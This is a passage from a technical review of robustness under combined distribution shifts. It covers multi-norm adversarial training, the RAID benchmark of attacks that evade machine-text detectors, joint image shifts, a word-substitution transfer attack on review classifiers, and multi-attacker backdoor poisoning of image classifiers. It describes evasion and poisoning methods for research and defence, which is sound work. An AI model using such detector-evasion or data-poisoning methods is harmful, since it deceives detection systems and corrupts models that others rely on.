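Networks can be trained separately and their weights averaged, instead of training one network on all the attacks together. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, started from one robust network, fine-tuned copies of it for other norms, and averaged the weights in various proportions. On CIFAR-10 the best average had a union accuracy of 42.0% over three norms, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on the worst of the three attacks for each image. The best average included the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks but not the ℓ2 network, which suggests that the ℓ2 attack added little new. Averaging does, however, let a user change the balance between norms without more training.

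Averaging did about as well as joint training for pairs of similar norms, but worse for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the most different pair. The paper's interpretation is that staying robust to both attacks gets harder as they become more different.

Progress since then has been gradual. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of attack limits, after adding a new form of regularisation to an existing method for several norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mixture of specialised sub-networks. On CIFAR-100, this raised union accuracy over three norms to 18.23%, from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, it rose from 37.52% to 39.65%. The network classified 73.58% of the unaltered images correctly, so some attack succeeds against nearly half of those. *Towards One-for-All Robustness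 Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also describes the gains from earlier approaches as limited, because new training objectives have helped only marginally and larger models and ensembles need too much computing.

Most of these methods also need a list of the attacks in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) drops this requirement and studies how to update a defended model when a new type of attack appears.

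### RAID as a factorial design

Programs that detect machine-written text face several sources of shift at once, because texts vary in their subject, in the model that generated them and in whether someone has tried to disguise them. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a benchmark that crosses these factors. They collected human-written documents from eight domains, about 2,000 from most of them, and had 11 language models each write a counterpart to every document. They then applied each of 11 attacks separately to every text.

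They also varied decoding, the procedure by which a language model picks its next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while sampling picks at random according to the probabilities. Either can be used with or without a repetition penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely, so there are four strategies. The penalty was available only for the six open models. The other five had two strategies each, which gives 6 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 34 machine-written versions of each document. With eight domains and 12 conditions (11 attacks and no attack), the design has 8 × 34 × 12 = 3,264 cells.

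In the two-level notation, each generator is a source and its decoding strategies are variations. Domains and attacks are other kinds of source. It is less clear whether a base model and its chat version are two sources or variations within one, because they share most of their training but detectors often treat them very differently.

Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured the share of machine-written texts it caught. The table shows some of the largest differences.

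| Factor | Role | Example of a large difference in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Source | GPTZero: 99.4% on ChatGPT, 24.8% on MPT |
| Domain | Source | RADAR, on ChatGPT text: 99.9% on news, 0.4% on reviews |
| Attack | Source | Originality: 85.0% with no attack, 9.3% with look-alike letters |
| Decoding | Variation | Up to 38 points lost through the repetition penalty |

These are extremes for particular detectors, so they do not give a general ranking. GPTZero lost only 0.3 points when letters were replaced with look-alikes from other alphabets, while five other detectors lost an average of 40.6. Some attacks improved detection. Paraphrasing raised Originality's rate by 11.7 points, perhaps because the paraphrased text was closer to what the detector had trained on. Still, the effect of the repetition penalty is striking because the penalty is an ordinary setting, not an attempt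 at evasion.

Part of GPTZero's drop in detection from ChatGPT to MPT texts may also come from decoding, because some of the MPT texts were generated with the repetition penalty and none of the ChatGPT texts were. Decoding can't explain the whole drop, since GPTZero caught 98.5% of the texts from LLaMA's chat model, some of which were also generated with the penalty.

The clearest evidence about unseen sources comes from a detector with public training data. It is a version of the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned on machine-written text that covered many subjects but came only from GPT-2.

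| Domain | GPT-2 (seen) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 99.6% | 69.4% | 41.5% | 64.0% |
| Books | 98.7% | 58.8% | 28.7% | 54.8% |
| Reddit | 99.2% | 43.7% | 25.2% | 47.7% |
| Reviews | 97.6% | 61.2% | 38.7% | 46.2% |
| Wikipedia | 95.9% | 69.5% | 33.2% | 37.3% |

The choice of domain changes detection by at most 3.7 points on text from the familiar generator, GPT-2, but by 16 to 27 points on text from the others. Domain and generator therefore interact, although detection of GPT-2 text is so close to 100% that there was little room for differences between domains.

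Whether this interaction counts as extra harm depends on the starting point. Performance drops by 62.3 points from GPT-2 news to Mistral's Wikipedia articles, which is more than the additive baseline of 39.3. It drops by 31.9 points from GPT-2's Wikipedia articles to Mistral news, which is less than the baseline of 54.9. The training data covered many subjects, so neither domain is an obvious starting point.

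Changing the generator and the decoding together could sharply reduce the share of generated text a detector catches. On news, the detector Binoculars caught every GPT-4 text written with greedy decoding but only 0.1% of the Mistral texts written with sampling and a repetition penalty. These are the best and worst results, and the losses from each change alone are not given alongside them, so they do not show that the changes compounded.

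### The same benchmark when the sources are familiar

A shared task on RAID then tested detectors on new documents without introducing new domains, generators or attacks. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, gave nine teams training data from all eight domains and all 11 generators, along with the code for the attacks. Two teams, Leidos and Pangram, achieved best detection rates of 99.4% and 99.3% at a 5% false-positive rate. Each caught 97.7% of the attacked texts. Binoculars, which was not trained on RAID, caught 79.0% without attacks and 71.3% with them.

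Leidos used DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of the RoBERTa-large network in one of the baselines, which had trained only on GPT-2 text and caught 55.7%. Exposure to the right sources therefore seems more likely than a better network to explain a gap of that size. The teams also used new training methods and cleaned up the text before classifying it, which could explain part of the improvement. Exposure to those sources was not enough by itself, since another team fine-tuned a RoBERTa network on part of the same data and reached only 81.3%.

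Some of the success may also be due to quirks of the benchmark. All the machine-written recipes had numbered steps and none of the human ones did. After Dugan and colleagues removed the most obvious clues of this kind, a RoBERTa detector's score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. The organisers also used the human texts in the test set to set a separate threshold for each domain. With 200 human documents per domain, a 5% false-positive rate means ten wrongly flagged documents. Someone who runs a detector on an unfamiliar kind of text has no such documents for setting the threshold.

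Detecting generated text is hard largely because some of it comes from generators missing from the detector's training data. The organisers warn that high scores on known generators do not imply success on new ones. As developers release more models, a detector's training data will cover a smaller share of the generators in use.

Familiarity helps much less against the image attacks. Networks trained on all three norms still have low union accuracy on those same norms. An important difference is that RAID's attackers do not know the detector and make only one attempt, so their edits stay the same however the defender trains. The image attackers have full access to the network and search for new changes after each round of training.

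## Experiments that combine two kinds of shift

RAID varies the test data. Researchers who also control the training data can create each shift alone and in combination while the target stays the same. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this with images in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They used over 100,000 models to compare 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and target data from eight datasets.

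### Shifts made from image attributes

Jeon and colleagues took their three basic shifts from Wiles and colleagues, whose 2022 comparison dealt mostly with one shift at a time. The simplest of the eight datasets, dSprites, illustrates all three. It contains pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, and the model has to name the shape. The object colour, background colour and size can each take three values.

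- Under a spurious correlation, nearly every square in the training data is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. Only 1% of the images break the pattern.
- Under low data drift, the training data contain far fewer red objects than yellow or blue ones.
- Under unseen data shift, the training data contain no blue objects at all.

In the target distribution, all 81 combinations of shape, colours and size are equally common. A red square is a square in both distributions, so all three shifts change the mix of images without changing the correct answer for any image. They are therefore kinds of covariate shift, although one could also call the spurious correlation a domain shift, because the colours within each shape change.

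Jeon and colleagues used three attributes in each dataset to create shifts. Each of the three kinds of shift can affect any of the three attributes, which gives nine single-shift cases. Two kinds of shift can affect two different attributes in 18 ways, and all three kinds can occur together in six ways. That makes 33 cases per dataset and 165 for the five datasets with labelled attributes. Three of these datasets show simple objects, one shows faces (CelebA) and one shows clothing (DeepFashion).

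The other three pairs use real-world data: wildlife photographs from camera traps (iWildCam), satellite images (fMoW) and tissue slides from several hospitals (Camelyon17). These contain natural mixtures of shifts, so they have no single-shift cases for comparison.

### Joint losses and single losses

Accuracy usually fell as the number of shifts rose. Low data drift and unseen values lowered accuracy more together than either did alone. The main exception was spurious correlation, which lowered accuracy more on its own than the other two did together. Adding either of them to it barely lowered accuracy further.

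Jeon and colleagues summarise this by saying that joint shifts are harder on average than single ones. This is weaker than claiming that joint losses exceed the additive baseline, which they do not calculate. For pairs that include a spurious correlation, their result suggests that joint losses fall below that baseline. If unseen values reduce accuracy on their own but barely reduce it further when a spurious correlation is already present, the joint loss must be smaller than the sum of the two separate losses.

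One likely reason is that a model can get each image wrong only once. Suppose one model names every shape by its colour and is right for only a third of the target images, a loss of 67 points from a perfect score. Another model has never seen one of the three background colours and errs on half of the images that have it, a loss of 17 points. The additive baseline is 83 points. But if one model has both faults and they are independent, the new background can add errors only among the third of images that the model still gets right, so the combined loss is 72 points.

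How much one shift dominates another must also depend on the strengths the experimenters chose for them. Exceptions made up 1% of the training images, so only about 11 of the 1,091 images in dSprites, and two or three of the 227 in CelebA, showed the model that colour or hair is not a reliable guide. A second shift might do more harm if the correlation were weaker.

Training set size also complicates the comparison. For Shapes3D, another collection of simple objects, the training set has 624 images under low data drift, 65 under spurious correlation, and 49 under spurious correlation with unseen values. A drop in accuracy from the first case to the last could be due to the smaller training set. Jeon and colleagues therefore equalised the sizes when they compared shifts, but they lacked suitable images, so their conclusion about joint and single shifts is based largely on two datasets, dSprites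 (coloured shapes) and CelebA (faces).

### Methods that help with more than one shift

Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, even if it was designed for only one. The table gives average accuracy over all the shifts, single and joint. "Pre-trained" networks had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Each row below the rows for the two plain networks gives the average for several methods.

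| Method | Attribute datasets, from scratch | Attribute datasets, pre-trained | Field datasets, from scratch | Field datasets, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ResNet50, a larger network | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| Augmentation (random changes to the training images) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Methods against spurious correlation | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
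| Methods that protect rare groups | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Methods for unseen domains | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| Methods for shift in general | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

On the attribute datasets, pre-training added 19 points to plain ResNet18 and augmentation added 7. The specialised methods helped little by comparison. With pre-training, all four groups of specialised methods scored lower on average than plain ResNet18, though a few individual methods beat it.

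*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results for models that combine several types of input, such as speech and video. Its tests include a motor running at speeds absent from training, and recordings of people expressing opinions in which both the language and the culture differ from training. Specialised methods did only marginally better than ordinary training. Each method had only ten random trials to find good settings, but so did ordinary training.

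The consistency across shifts may arise because networks trained on a few hundred images tend to memorise them, so anything that reduces memorising should help under every shift. Augmentation also raised ResNet18's accuracy when the training data were uniform and there was no shift. If this explanation is right, a method would look robust to many shifts when it is actually compensating for a small training set. Jeon and colleagues repeated the experiments on Shapes3D and CelebA with training sets up to three times as large and found broadly the same trend, but even then the sets for spurious correlation had only 194 and 340 images.

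According to Jeon and colleagues, Wiles and colleagues had also found that pre-training and augmentation help in many situations, but that the best method varies with the dataset and the shift. The two findings are compatible, since a method can help in almost every case without being the best in any of them.

The case for augmentation is weaker on the field datasets. Without pre-training, augmentation scored 2.7 points below plain ResNet18. With pre-training it scored 6.7 points above, but the two may not have used the same network. Jeon and colleagues say that every method used ResNet18 as its base, but the memory use they list for augmentation on iWildCam matches ResNet50's (11,640 MiB) and is far above ResNet18's (3,274 MiB). If the field experiments with augmentation used ResNet50, the gain from augmentation was only about half a point.

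The accuracy of vision-language models, which can classify images from a written instruction without further training, varied even more between datasets. The models in the study, which date from 2021 to 2024, averaged 82.3% on the attribute datasets and 32.2% on the field datasets. LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified 4.6% of the iWildCam animals before fine-tuning on that dataset and 91.1% after. As with the detectors on RAID, exposure to the right kind of data mattered far more than the choice of method.

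### Joint shifts in label shares and in physical simulations

None of the attribute experiments was designed to test the combination that affected the pneumonia clinic, in which the share of each label and the appearance of its examples change together. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) directly addresses this combination. In a wildlife survey, for example, some species are more common in one habitat than in another, and the same species may also look different in images from different habitats. The paper derives an upper bound on the error in an unseen domain, with separate parts for the two changes. It also proposes a training method and reports that it performs better than earlier methods under such joint shifts.

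Classification accuracy has a floor, which limits how much harm a second shift can do, but the error in numerical predictions can grow without limit. *SIMSHIFT* (2025) tests networks that stand in for slow physical simulations, including one of hot rolling, in which rollers flatten a heated slab of metal. In its main test, the target data differ from the training data in how much the rollers reduce the slab's thickness. A further test also changes the slab's surface temperature. For every network architecture, the gap in error between training and target data was larger with both changes than with the first alone. This supports the claim that joint shifts are harder than single ones, but no test changes only the temperature, so there is no additive baseline.

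### An attack prepared on other reviews

Datta's *Learn2Weight* experiments do include both single shifts as well as the combination. They use Amazon product reviews, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative ones in each product category. A defender trains a classifier on one category, such as books, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The attacker knows what the classifier is for but cannot see its training data, its weights or even its answers. The attack has four steps:

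1. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on a different category, such as magazines.
2. The attacker keeps the test reviews from that category that the substitute classifies correctly.
3. The attacker replaces words in these reviews until the substitute gets them wrong. A program picks positions at random, up to 40% of the words. For each position, it works out which direction of change would increase the substitute's loss and inserts a nearby word in roughly that direction.
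4. The attacker submits the altered reviews to the defender's classifier.

The reviews in step 4 differ from the defender's training data in two ways: they are about another product, and someone has tampered with them. Datta calls this a combination of domain shift and label shift, using "label shift" in the attack sense.

The replacements are meant to leave the opinion unchanged, but some change it. A film described as "clever" and "insightful" becomes "sane" and "thoughtful", which is still praise. But a "very good" workout becomes an "awfully okay" one, and a human reader might well no longer call that review positive. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable answers to a changed text.

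The book classifier is right on 88.0% of book reviews. It scores 74.5% on unaltered magazine reviews, a loss of 13.5 points, and 52.5% on book reviews attacked by someone who also trained on books, a loss of 35.5 points. If the two losses added, the loss under both shifts would be 49.0 points. The classifier scores 39.5% on attacked magazine reviews, a loss of 48.5 points.

Datta reports such figures for nine pairs of categories. The losses below, in percentage points, follow from them.

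| Classifier | Reviews, as headed in the paper | Domain shift alone | Attack alone | Sum | Both | Both minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Magazines | 13.5 | 35.5 | 49.0 | 48.5 | −0.5 |
| Books | Baby products | 15.4 | 35.5 | 50.9 | 48.2 | −2.7 |
| Books | DVDs | 23.4 | 35.5 | 58.9 | 45.9 | −13.0 |
| Magazines | Baby products | 28.7 | 39.0 | 67.7 | 61.7 | −6.0 |
| Magazines | DVDs | 29.7 | 39.0 | 68.7 | 59.4 | −9.3 |
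| Magazines | Books | 22.1 | 39.0 | 61.1 | 57.9 | −3.2 |
| Baby products | DVDs | 23.8 | 25.8 | 49.6 | 50.4 | +0.8 |
| Baby products | Books | 26.6 | 25.8 | 52.4 | 52.5 | +0.1 |
| Baby products | Magazines | 22.5 | 25.8 | 48.3 | 48.9 | +0.6 |

In every pair, the joint shift did more harm than either shift alone, as Datta set out to show. Six of the nine joint losses were below the sum of the two separate losses, by up to 13 points, and the other three were above it by less than one point. On average, the joint loss was 3.7 points below the sum.

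Whether the shifts compound depends on the choice of baseline. One could instead expect each shift to remove a fixed proportion of the correct answers. The book classifier keeps 85% of its accuracy on magazine reviews and 60% under attack, so it would keep about 51% under both and score 44.4%. It scored 39.5%. By this proportional baseline, the joint shift did more harm than expected in eight of the nine pairs. The additive baseline is more natural for counting extra mistakes.

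In an appendix to the paper, Datta uses a rough model to explain why the joint loss need not equal the sum of the separate losses. The model treats the classifier's score for each label as the sum of a contribution from the original text and one from each perturbation. Suppose that unfamiliar product vocabulary and the attacker's replacements each cut the lead of "positive" over "negative" by 0.2. A review with a lead of 0.3 is then misclassified only when both changes occur. A review with a lead of 0.1 is misclassified under either change, but still counts as only one mistake when both occur. Whether the joint loss exceeds the sum therefore depends on how many reviews are of each type, even though the effects on the scores add exactly.

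### How rough the comparison is

The four accuracies behind each interaction come from more than one set of reviews. Datta used the complete test set from the other category to measure the effect of domain shift, but attacked only reviews that had passed the filter in step 2.

The filter could change the results substantially. For the baby-product classifier on magazine reviews, the joint loss seems to exceed the sum of the single-shift losses by 0.6 points. The classifier scored 66.5% on all magazine reviews. If the attacker's magazine classifier is as good as the defender's, which was right on 96% of them, the baby-product classifier could have scored anywhere from 65.1% to 69.3% on the filtered ones. Within its own category, if the substitute was the same model, it would have been right on every filtered review before the attack, instead of on 89%. Measured from 100%, both single-shift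 losses are larger, and they sum to between 67.5 and 71.7 points. The joint loss is then 59.9 points, which is 8 to 12 below the sum.

Some of these differences may also be due to chance. Datta kept 20% of the data for testing, or 400 reviews per category. An interaction combines four accuracies, each measured on 400 reviews, so its standard error is about 4 points. Only the differences of 13.0 and 9.3 points are more than twice that. The data therefore give no good evidence that the joint losses exceed the sum of the separate losses, and only modest evidence that they fall short of it.

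### Whether similar domains do more harm

Datta also claims that an attack does more harm when the attacker's category resembles the defender's, although one would expect a classifier to do worse on less familiar reviews. The reasoning is that a substitute trained on similar data will resemble the defender's classifier, so word changes that fool one will tend to fool the other. On very different data, the defender's classifier would be guessing, and with two labels it would be right half the time, whereas an effective attack can push accuracy well below half. Datta limits the claim to tasks with few labels, because a random guess among a thousand labels is almost always wrong.

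The evidence is the nine pairs, and each classifier's accuracies under attack differ by at most 3.8 points. Datta measures the similarity of two categories by the share of vocabulary they have in common and by transfer loss, which is the classifier's error on the other category minus its error on its own. Accuracy under attack has a correlation of −0.22 with shared vocabulary and 0.32 with transfer loss. Both correlations have the sign Datta predicts, but with nine pairs a correlation would need to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level.

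The table also doesn't match the text. For the book classifier, the text gives an accuracy of 39.8% on attacked magazine reviews and 42.1% on attacked baby-product reviews, but the table lists these figures under baby products and DVDs. The version of Datta's paper in the conference proceedings has the same mismatch. A later table, on defences, differs from the first one. For the magazine classifier, it swaps the figures for baby products and books, and for the baby-product classifier, it swaps those for DVDs and books.

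The first table's headings are probably wrong, because they give inconsistent figures for shared vocabulary. The overlap between books and magazines should be the same whichever category the defender uses, but under the printed headings it is 0.455 in one place and 0.260 in another. With the headings from the text and the later table, every pair that appears twice has the same value both times: 0.381 for books and magazines, 0.255 for books and baby products, and 0.260 for magazines and baby products. If those headings are right, the book classifier's 74.5% and 39.5% are for DVD reviews rather than magazine reviews. The sums above do not depend on the names, provided that each column of figures belongs together.

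More seriously, the transfer losses don't follow from the printed accuracies. The book classifier errs on 12.0% of book reviews and 25.5% of those in the first column, so the transfer loss should be 0.135, but the table gives 0.000. All nine printed values are below 0.08, while the values calculated from the accuracies range from 0.135 to 0.297. Training on the attacker's category and testing on the defender's, instead of the reverse, doesn't reproduce the printed values either.

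With the recalculated transfer losses, the correlation with accuracy under attack changes from 0.32 to −0.61, so less similar categories appear to do more harm. This correlation is also not statistically significant, and differences between the three classifiers may partly explain it. Only the book classifier still follows the order that Datta describes. These nine pairs do not support the claim, though it may still be true, since the argument about similar substitutes is plausible.

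### Predicting new weights for each review

Adversarial training is a standard defence against altered inputs, but here the defender doesn't know which category the attacker will use. Datta's defence, Learn2Weight, instead changes the classifier's weights for each review it receives. The defender prepares it using only data from the defender's own category:

1. The defender makes ten altered versions of the training reviews with the same word-replacement method. The program starts with strong alterations and weakens them until the classifier's extra error on the altered reviews is at most 10 points. It also favours versions that differ from one another.
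2. The defender trains a copy of the classifier on each version and records how its weights differ from the original weights.
3. A second network learns to predict this difference in weights from the text of a review.
4. When a new review arrives, the second network predicts a change in the weights, the program adds it to the original weights, and the adjusted classifier labels the review.

The second network outputs a number for every weight in the classifier, so Datta kept the classifier small. In the main tests, the classifier was a 64-unit LSTM, a network that reads text word by word.

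The next table compares Learn2Weight with the best of three other defences for each pair. The three are ordinary adversarial training, adversarial training on the ten altered versions, and defensive distillation, which trains a new classifier on the probabilities that the first one outputs. The table uses the headings from Datta's later table and adds the accuracy on unaltered reviews from the matching columns of the earlier one.

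| Classifier | Reviews | Unaltered, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, best other defence | Attacked, Learn2Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazines | Baby products | 73.9% | 38.1% | 63.9% | 79.6% |
| Magazines | DVDs | 66.3% | 36.6% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Magazines | Books | 67.3% | 34.3% | 65.7% | 84.3% |
| Baby products | DVDs | 62.4% | 36.5% | 60.4% | 77.4% |
| Baby products | Books | 65.2% | 38.6% | 62.9% | 75.1% |
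| Baby products | Magazines | 66.5% | 40.1% | 66.1% | 73.7% |

Learn2Weight was the best defence for every pair, usually by more than 10 points. It averaged 79.1%, while adversarial training on the ten altered versions averaged 61.3%, hardly better than ordinary adversarial training at 60.8%. The ten versions alone therefore do not explain Learn2Weight's advantage, and adjusting the weights for each review seems to matter.

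However, the results are in one respect better than the explanation predicts. With Learn2Weight, the classifiers scored 6 to 18 points higher on attacked reviews than the undefended classifiers did on unaltered reviews from the same category. Undoing the attack completely would only restore the accuracy on unaltered reviews, so the defence must also have corrected mistakes caused by the change of product, even though it was trained only on altered reviews of the original product.

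The filter in step 2 of the attack could explain part of the gain, since it removes reviews that are hard to classify. It could not explain the whole gain for the baby-product classifier on magazine reviews, where Learn2Weight reached 73.7% accuracy and the filter could account for at most 69.3% under the assumptions above. Datta says the defence does not reduce ordinary accuracy, but both tables of defence results cover only attacked reviews. Testing the defended classifier on unaltered reviews from its own and other categories would show how much of the gain comes from handling unfamiliar products.

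A second set of tests varied the attacker's substitute model but kept the defender's classifier the same. The substitutes ranged from logistic regression, a linear model, to the language model BERT. Across nine pairs of categories, accuracy under attack was between 31.5% and 49.3%, and Learn2Weight raised it to between 67.8% and 85.5%. The attacker did not need to use the same type of network as the defender. Attacks prepared on a convolutional network reduced average accuracy to 35.0%, compared with 39.2% for attacks prepared on an LSTM like the defender's.

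These tests also indicate how much the figures vary. For the book classifier and DVD reviews with an LSTM substitute, accuracy under attack was 41.3%, compared with 42.1% in the earlier table under its printed heading, or 39.5% under the heading that is probably correct. These gaps are about as large as some of the differences used to support the claim about similar domains.

In all these tests, the attacker prepared the reviews against an undefended substitute model. An attacker who knew about Learn2Weight could build a defended substitute and search for word changes that still fooled it, much as the image attackers did in the earlier experiments. Learn2Weight's results therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't respond to the defence.

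## Experiments with several attackers on one training set

The attacker in the review experiments worked alone and changed only the test data. But when training data comes from many contributors, for instance through scraping images from the web, several attackers who don't know about each other may tamper with the same training set. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta and co-authors test what happens when each attacker plants a separate backdoor.

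### Success rates as attackers join

Datta and co-authors trained ResNet-18 on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The attackers together supplied 60% of the pooled data in equal shares, and the model's owner supplied the rest. Each attacker added their own random-pixel trigger and a false label to 20% of the images they contributed. After training, each attacker added their trigger to held-out test images.

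| Attackers | Each one's triggered images, as share of the pool | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | MNIST: attack success | MNIST: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 6% | 45.4% | 89.4% | 45.0% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 22.3% | 88.6% | 15.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 12.7% | 79.2% | 8.6% | 72.2% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 9.3% | 74.5% | 5.1% | 68.1% |

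Datta and co-authors call this fall in attack success "backfiring". Backdoors affect one another, so two attackers each succeed about half as often as a lone attacker, and together they gain no more than one would alone. The owner also loses, because clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 18 points when the number of attackers rises from one to 100.

The figures for four and five attackers are uncertain. In separate tests of poison rates, five attackers on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 12.7% rather than 22.3%. Four attackers who all used the label "bird" averaged 13.1% in those tests but 48.5% in the tests of target labels, although the poison rate was the same. Many of the success rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each attacker had only about 60 test images. With so few images, chance could produce a ten-point gap between two attackers, but not a 35-point gap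 between two averages.

### Dilution or interference

Attack success falls steeply at first and then levels off, although Datta and co-authors describe the fall as linear. Adding a second attacker lowers the first attacker's success by 47 points, and at that rate success would reach zero with the third. The next three attackers together lower it by only 23 points, and the last 90 lower it by about 3.

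The measured rates fit inverse proportion better. Dividing the lone attacker's 92.5% by two, five and ten gives 46.3%, 18.5% and 9.3%, not far from the 45.4%, 22.3% and 12.7% measured with that many attackers. With 100 attackers, the same division gives less than 1%, but the measured rate is 9.3%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Each attacker's share of the pool falls in the same proportion, so these results cannot distinguish interference by the newcomers' triggers from dilution, which honest newcomers would also cause.

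Datta and Shadbolt separate the two in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* by fixing the number of triggered images per attacker. When they compared four image collections, each attacker's triggered images made up 0.44% of the pool (264 of 60,000 images for CIFAR-10), whether there was one attacker or 100. Going from 100 attackers to one in this design would have much the same effect as replacing 99 attackers with honest contributors, so this comparison is the control that the earlier experiment lacked. Each trigger replaced about 55% of the pixels in an image.

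| Images | Attack success, 1 attacker | Attack success, 100 attackers | Triggered images classified correctly, 1 attacker | Triggered images classified correctly, 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 27.5% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 98.1% | 12.3% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| STL-10 (similar objects, other photographs) | 100.0% | 12.6% | 10.9% | 10.0% |

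Attack success falls sharply even though no attacker has lost any data. Dilution may have contributed to the fall in the earlier experiment, but it can't explain this one. On CIFAR-10, though, the standard deviation of the success rate across the 100 attackers was 14 points, larger than the average, so a few must have done much better than the rest.

This result is also evidence against the explanation that a trigger becomes too rare within its target class. The attackers chose their target labels at random, so with 100 attackers about ten chose each label. Their triggered images replaced clean ones, and the number of images per label stayed near 6,000. A given trigger was therefore on about 4% of the images with its target label in both cases.

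### Conflicting labels

The most likely cause is that similar patterns of noise come with contradictory labels. Datta and Shadbolt tested this with five attackers on CIFAR-10, each of whom had triggered images equal to about 0.5% of the pool. They varied how many attackers chose the same target label and how much of each image the trigger replaced. Averaging the five attackers' success rates gives:

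| Pixels replaced | Five different labels | Two attackers share a label | All five share a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14.6% | 17.5% | 38.2% |
| 55% | 6.6% | 20.5% | 93.7% |
| 95% | 31.3% | 19.4% | 98.4% |

In these experiments, adding attackers lowered the success rate only when they had different target labels. With 55% of pixels replaced, a lone attacker in the comparison of image collections succeeded 89.8% of the time. Five attackers with different target labels averaged 6.6%, and five with the same label averaged 93.7%. The two experiments differ slightly in how much data the owner supplied, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

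With 100 attackers who all chose "deer", the average reached 99.8%. About half of the pool was then noisy images labeled "deer", so the model could simply learn that noise means deer. Although the attackers used different triggers, their attacks were in effect variations of the same attack.

Choosing the same label helps attackers only if most of them do it. When 40 of the 100 attackers chose "deer" and the other 60 chose among three other labels, the average was 30.8%, compared with 20.4% when five labels were equally popular. With five attackers, the two who shared a label did no better than the other three in most of the tests.

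Datta and Shadbolt also tested backdoor adversarial training, a defence in which the owner puts other random triggers on some of the clean images and keeps their true labels. When five attackers used the same label and triggers covering 55% of the image, the defence reduced their average success from 93.7% to 27.4%. When the five used different labels, it raised average success from 6.6% to 15.4%, perhaps because it weakened the conflict between the triggers. Datta and Shadbolt also found that some other defences designed for a single attacker increased the attackers' collective success.

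Datta and Shadbolt treat the contest as a game in which the attackers gain whatever the owner loses. At equilibrium, the attackers use random triggers, the owner uses a defence, and the attack success rate is 20.3%, averaged over several choices of label. They acknowledge that attackers who could agree on both random triggers and a common label would reach 27.4%, so the equilibrium describes attackers who fail to coordinate.

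### Triggers designed not to collide

If similar triggers interfere, attackers might do better with very different ones. Datta and Shadbolt tried this by generating one random pattern and transforming it with a different orthogonal matrix for each attacker. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and these were meant to make the triggers point in unrelated directions.

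These attacks failed almost completely. Average success stayed near 10% when the attackers' labels differed. When five attackers shared a label and the random pattern covered 55% of the image, it rose only to about 15%, and with 100 attackers sharing a label it was 23.8%. Datta and Shadbolt conclude that coordinating the distance between triggers is futile.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the new triggers were probably also much fainter. The printed formula multiplies each pixel of the trigger by an entry of the matrix, and for a 32-by-32 image these entries typically have a magnitude of around 0.18. The model also classified 55% to 60% of the images with these triggers correctly, compared with 11% to 16% for the equally dense random triggers when labels differed. A fair comparison would require a lone attacker with one of the new triggers. If that attacker also failed, interference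 would not explain the low success among five or 100 attackers.

### Theoretical explanations

Datta and Shadbolt offer two theorems. According to Theorem 1, as the number of attackers grows without limit, the model's answer to a triggered image becomes a random draw from all the labels. With ten labels, each attacker's success rate would then approach 10%. In their proof sketch, they treat the model's output as the sum of separate contributions from the image and the triggers. They then argue that many different triggers amount to random input, which leads to random answers.

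The measured success rates are often near 10%, but the 100 attackers who all chose "deer" succeeded 99.8% of the time, so the theorem cannot hold for every choice of labels. Its argument makes sense only when the labels are close to random, and in that case the low success rates are mostly due to conflicting labels.

Theorem 2 is about capacity. Datta and Shadbolt picture each backdoor as a small subnetwork inside the model. Training adds a subnetwork only if it lowers the total loss over everyone's data, and a model of fixed size has room for a limited number. A lone attacker's subnetwork has to fit only one set of triggered images. With many attackers, a subnetwork that fits one trigger may increase the loss on the others, so training would tend to leave it out.

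Datta and Shadbolt tested ten architectures, from a network with 15,722 weights to one with about 129 million. With five attackers, average success was below 40% in all of them. If capacity were the main constraint, larger models should hold more backdoors. Datta and Shadbolt concede that neither this result nor the one on distant triggers fits an explanation based on capacity, and suggest that the triggers collide inside the model even when they look far apart.

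Datta and Shadbolt also compared the weights of small networks trained with one, 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers. The networks with several attackers had similar weights to one another but not to the network with one attacker. If training added a subnetwork for each trigger, the weights should keep changing as attackers join, so they infer that training adds only a few subnetworks. This is indirect evidence, since comparing weights does not identify which triggers a network has learned.

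### Raising the poison rate

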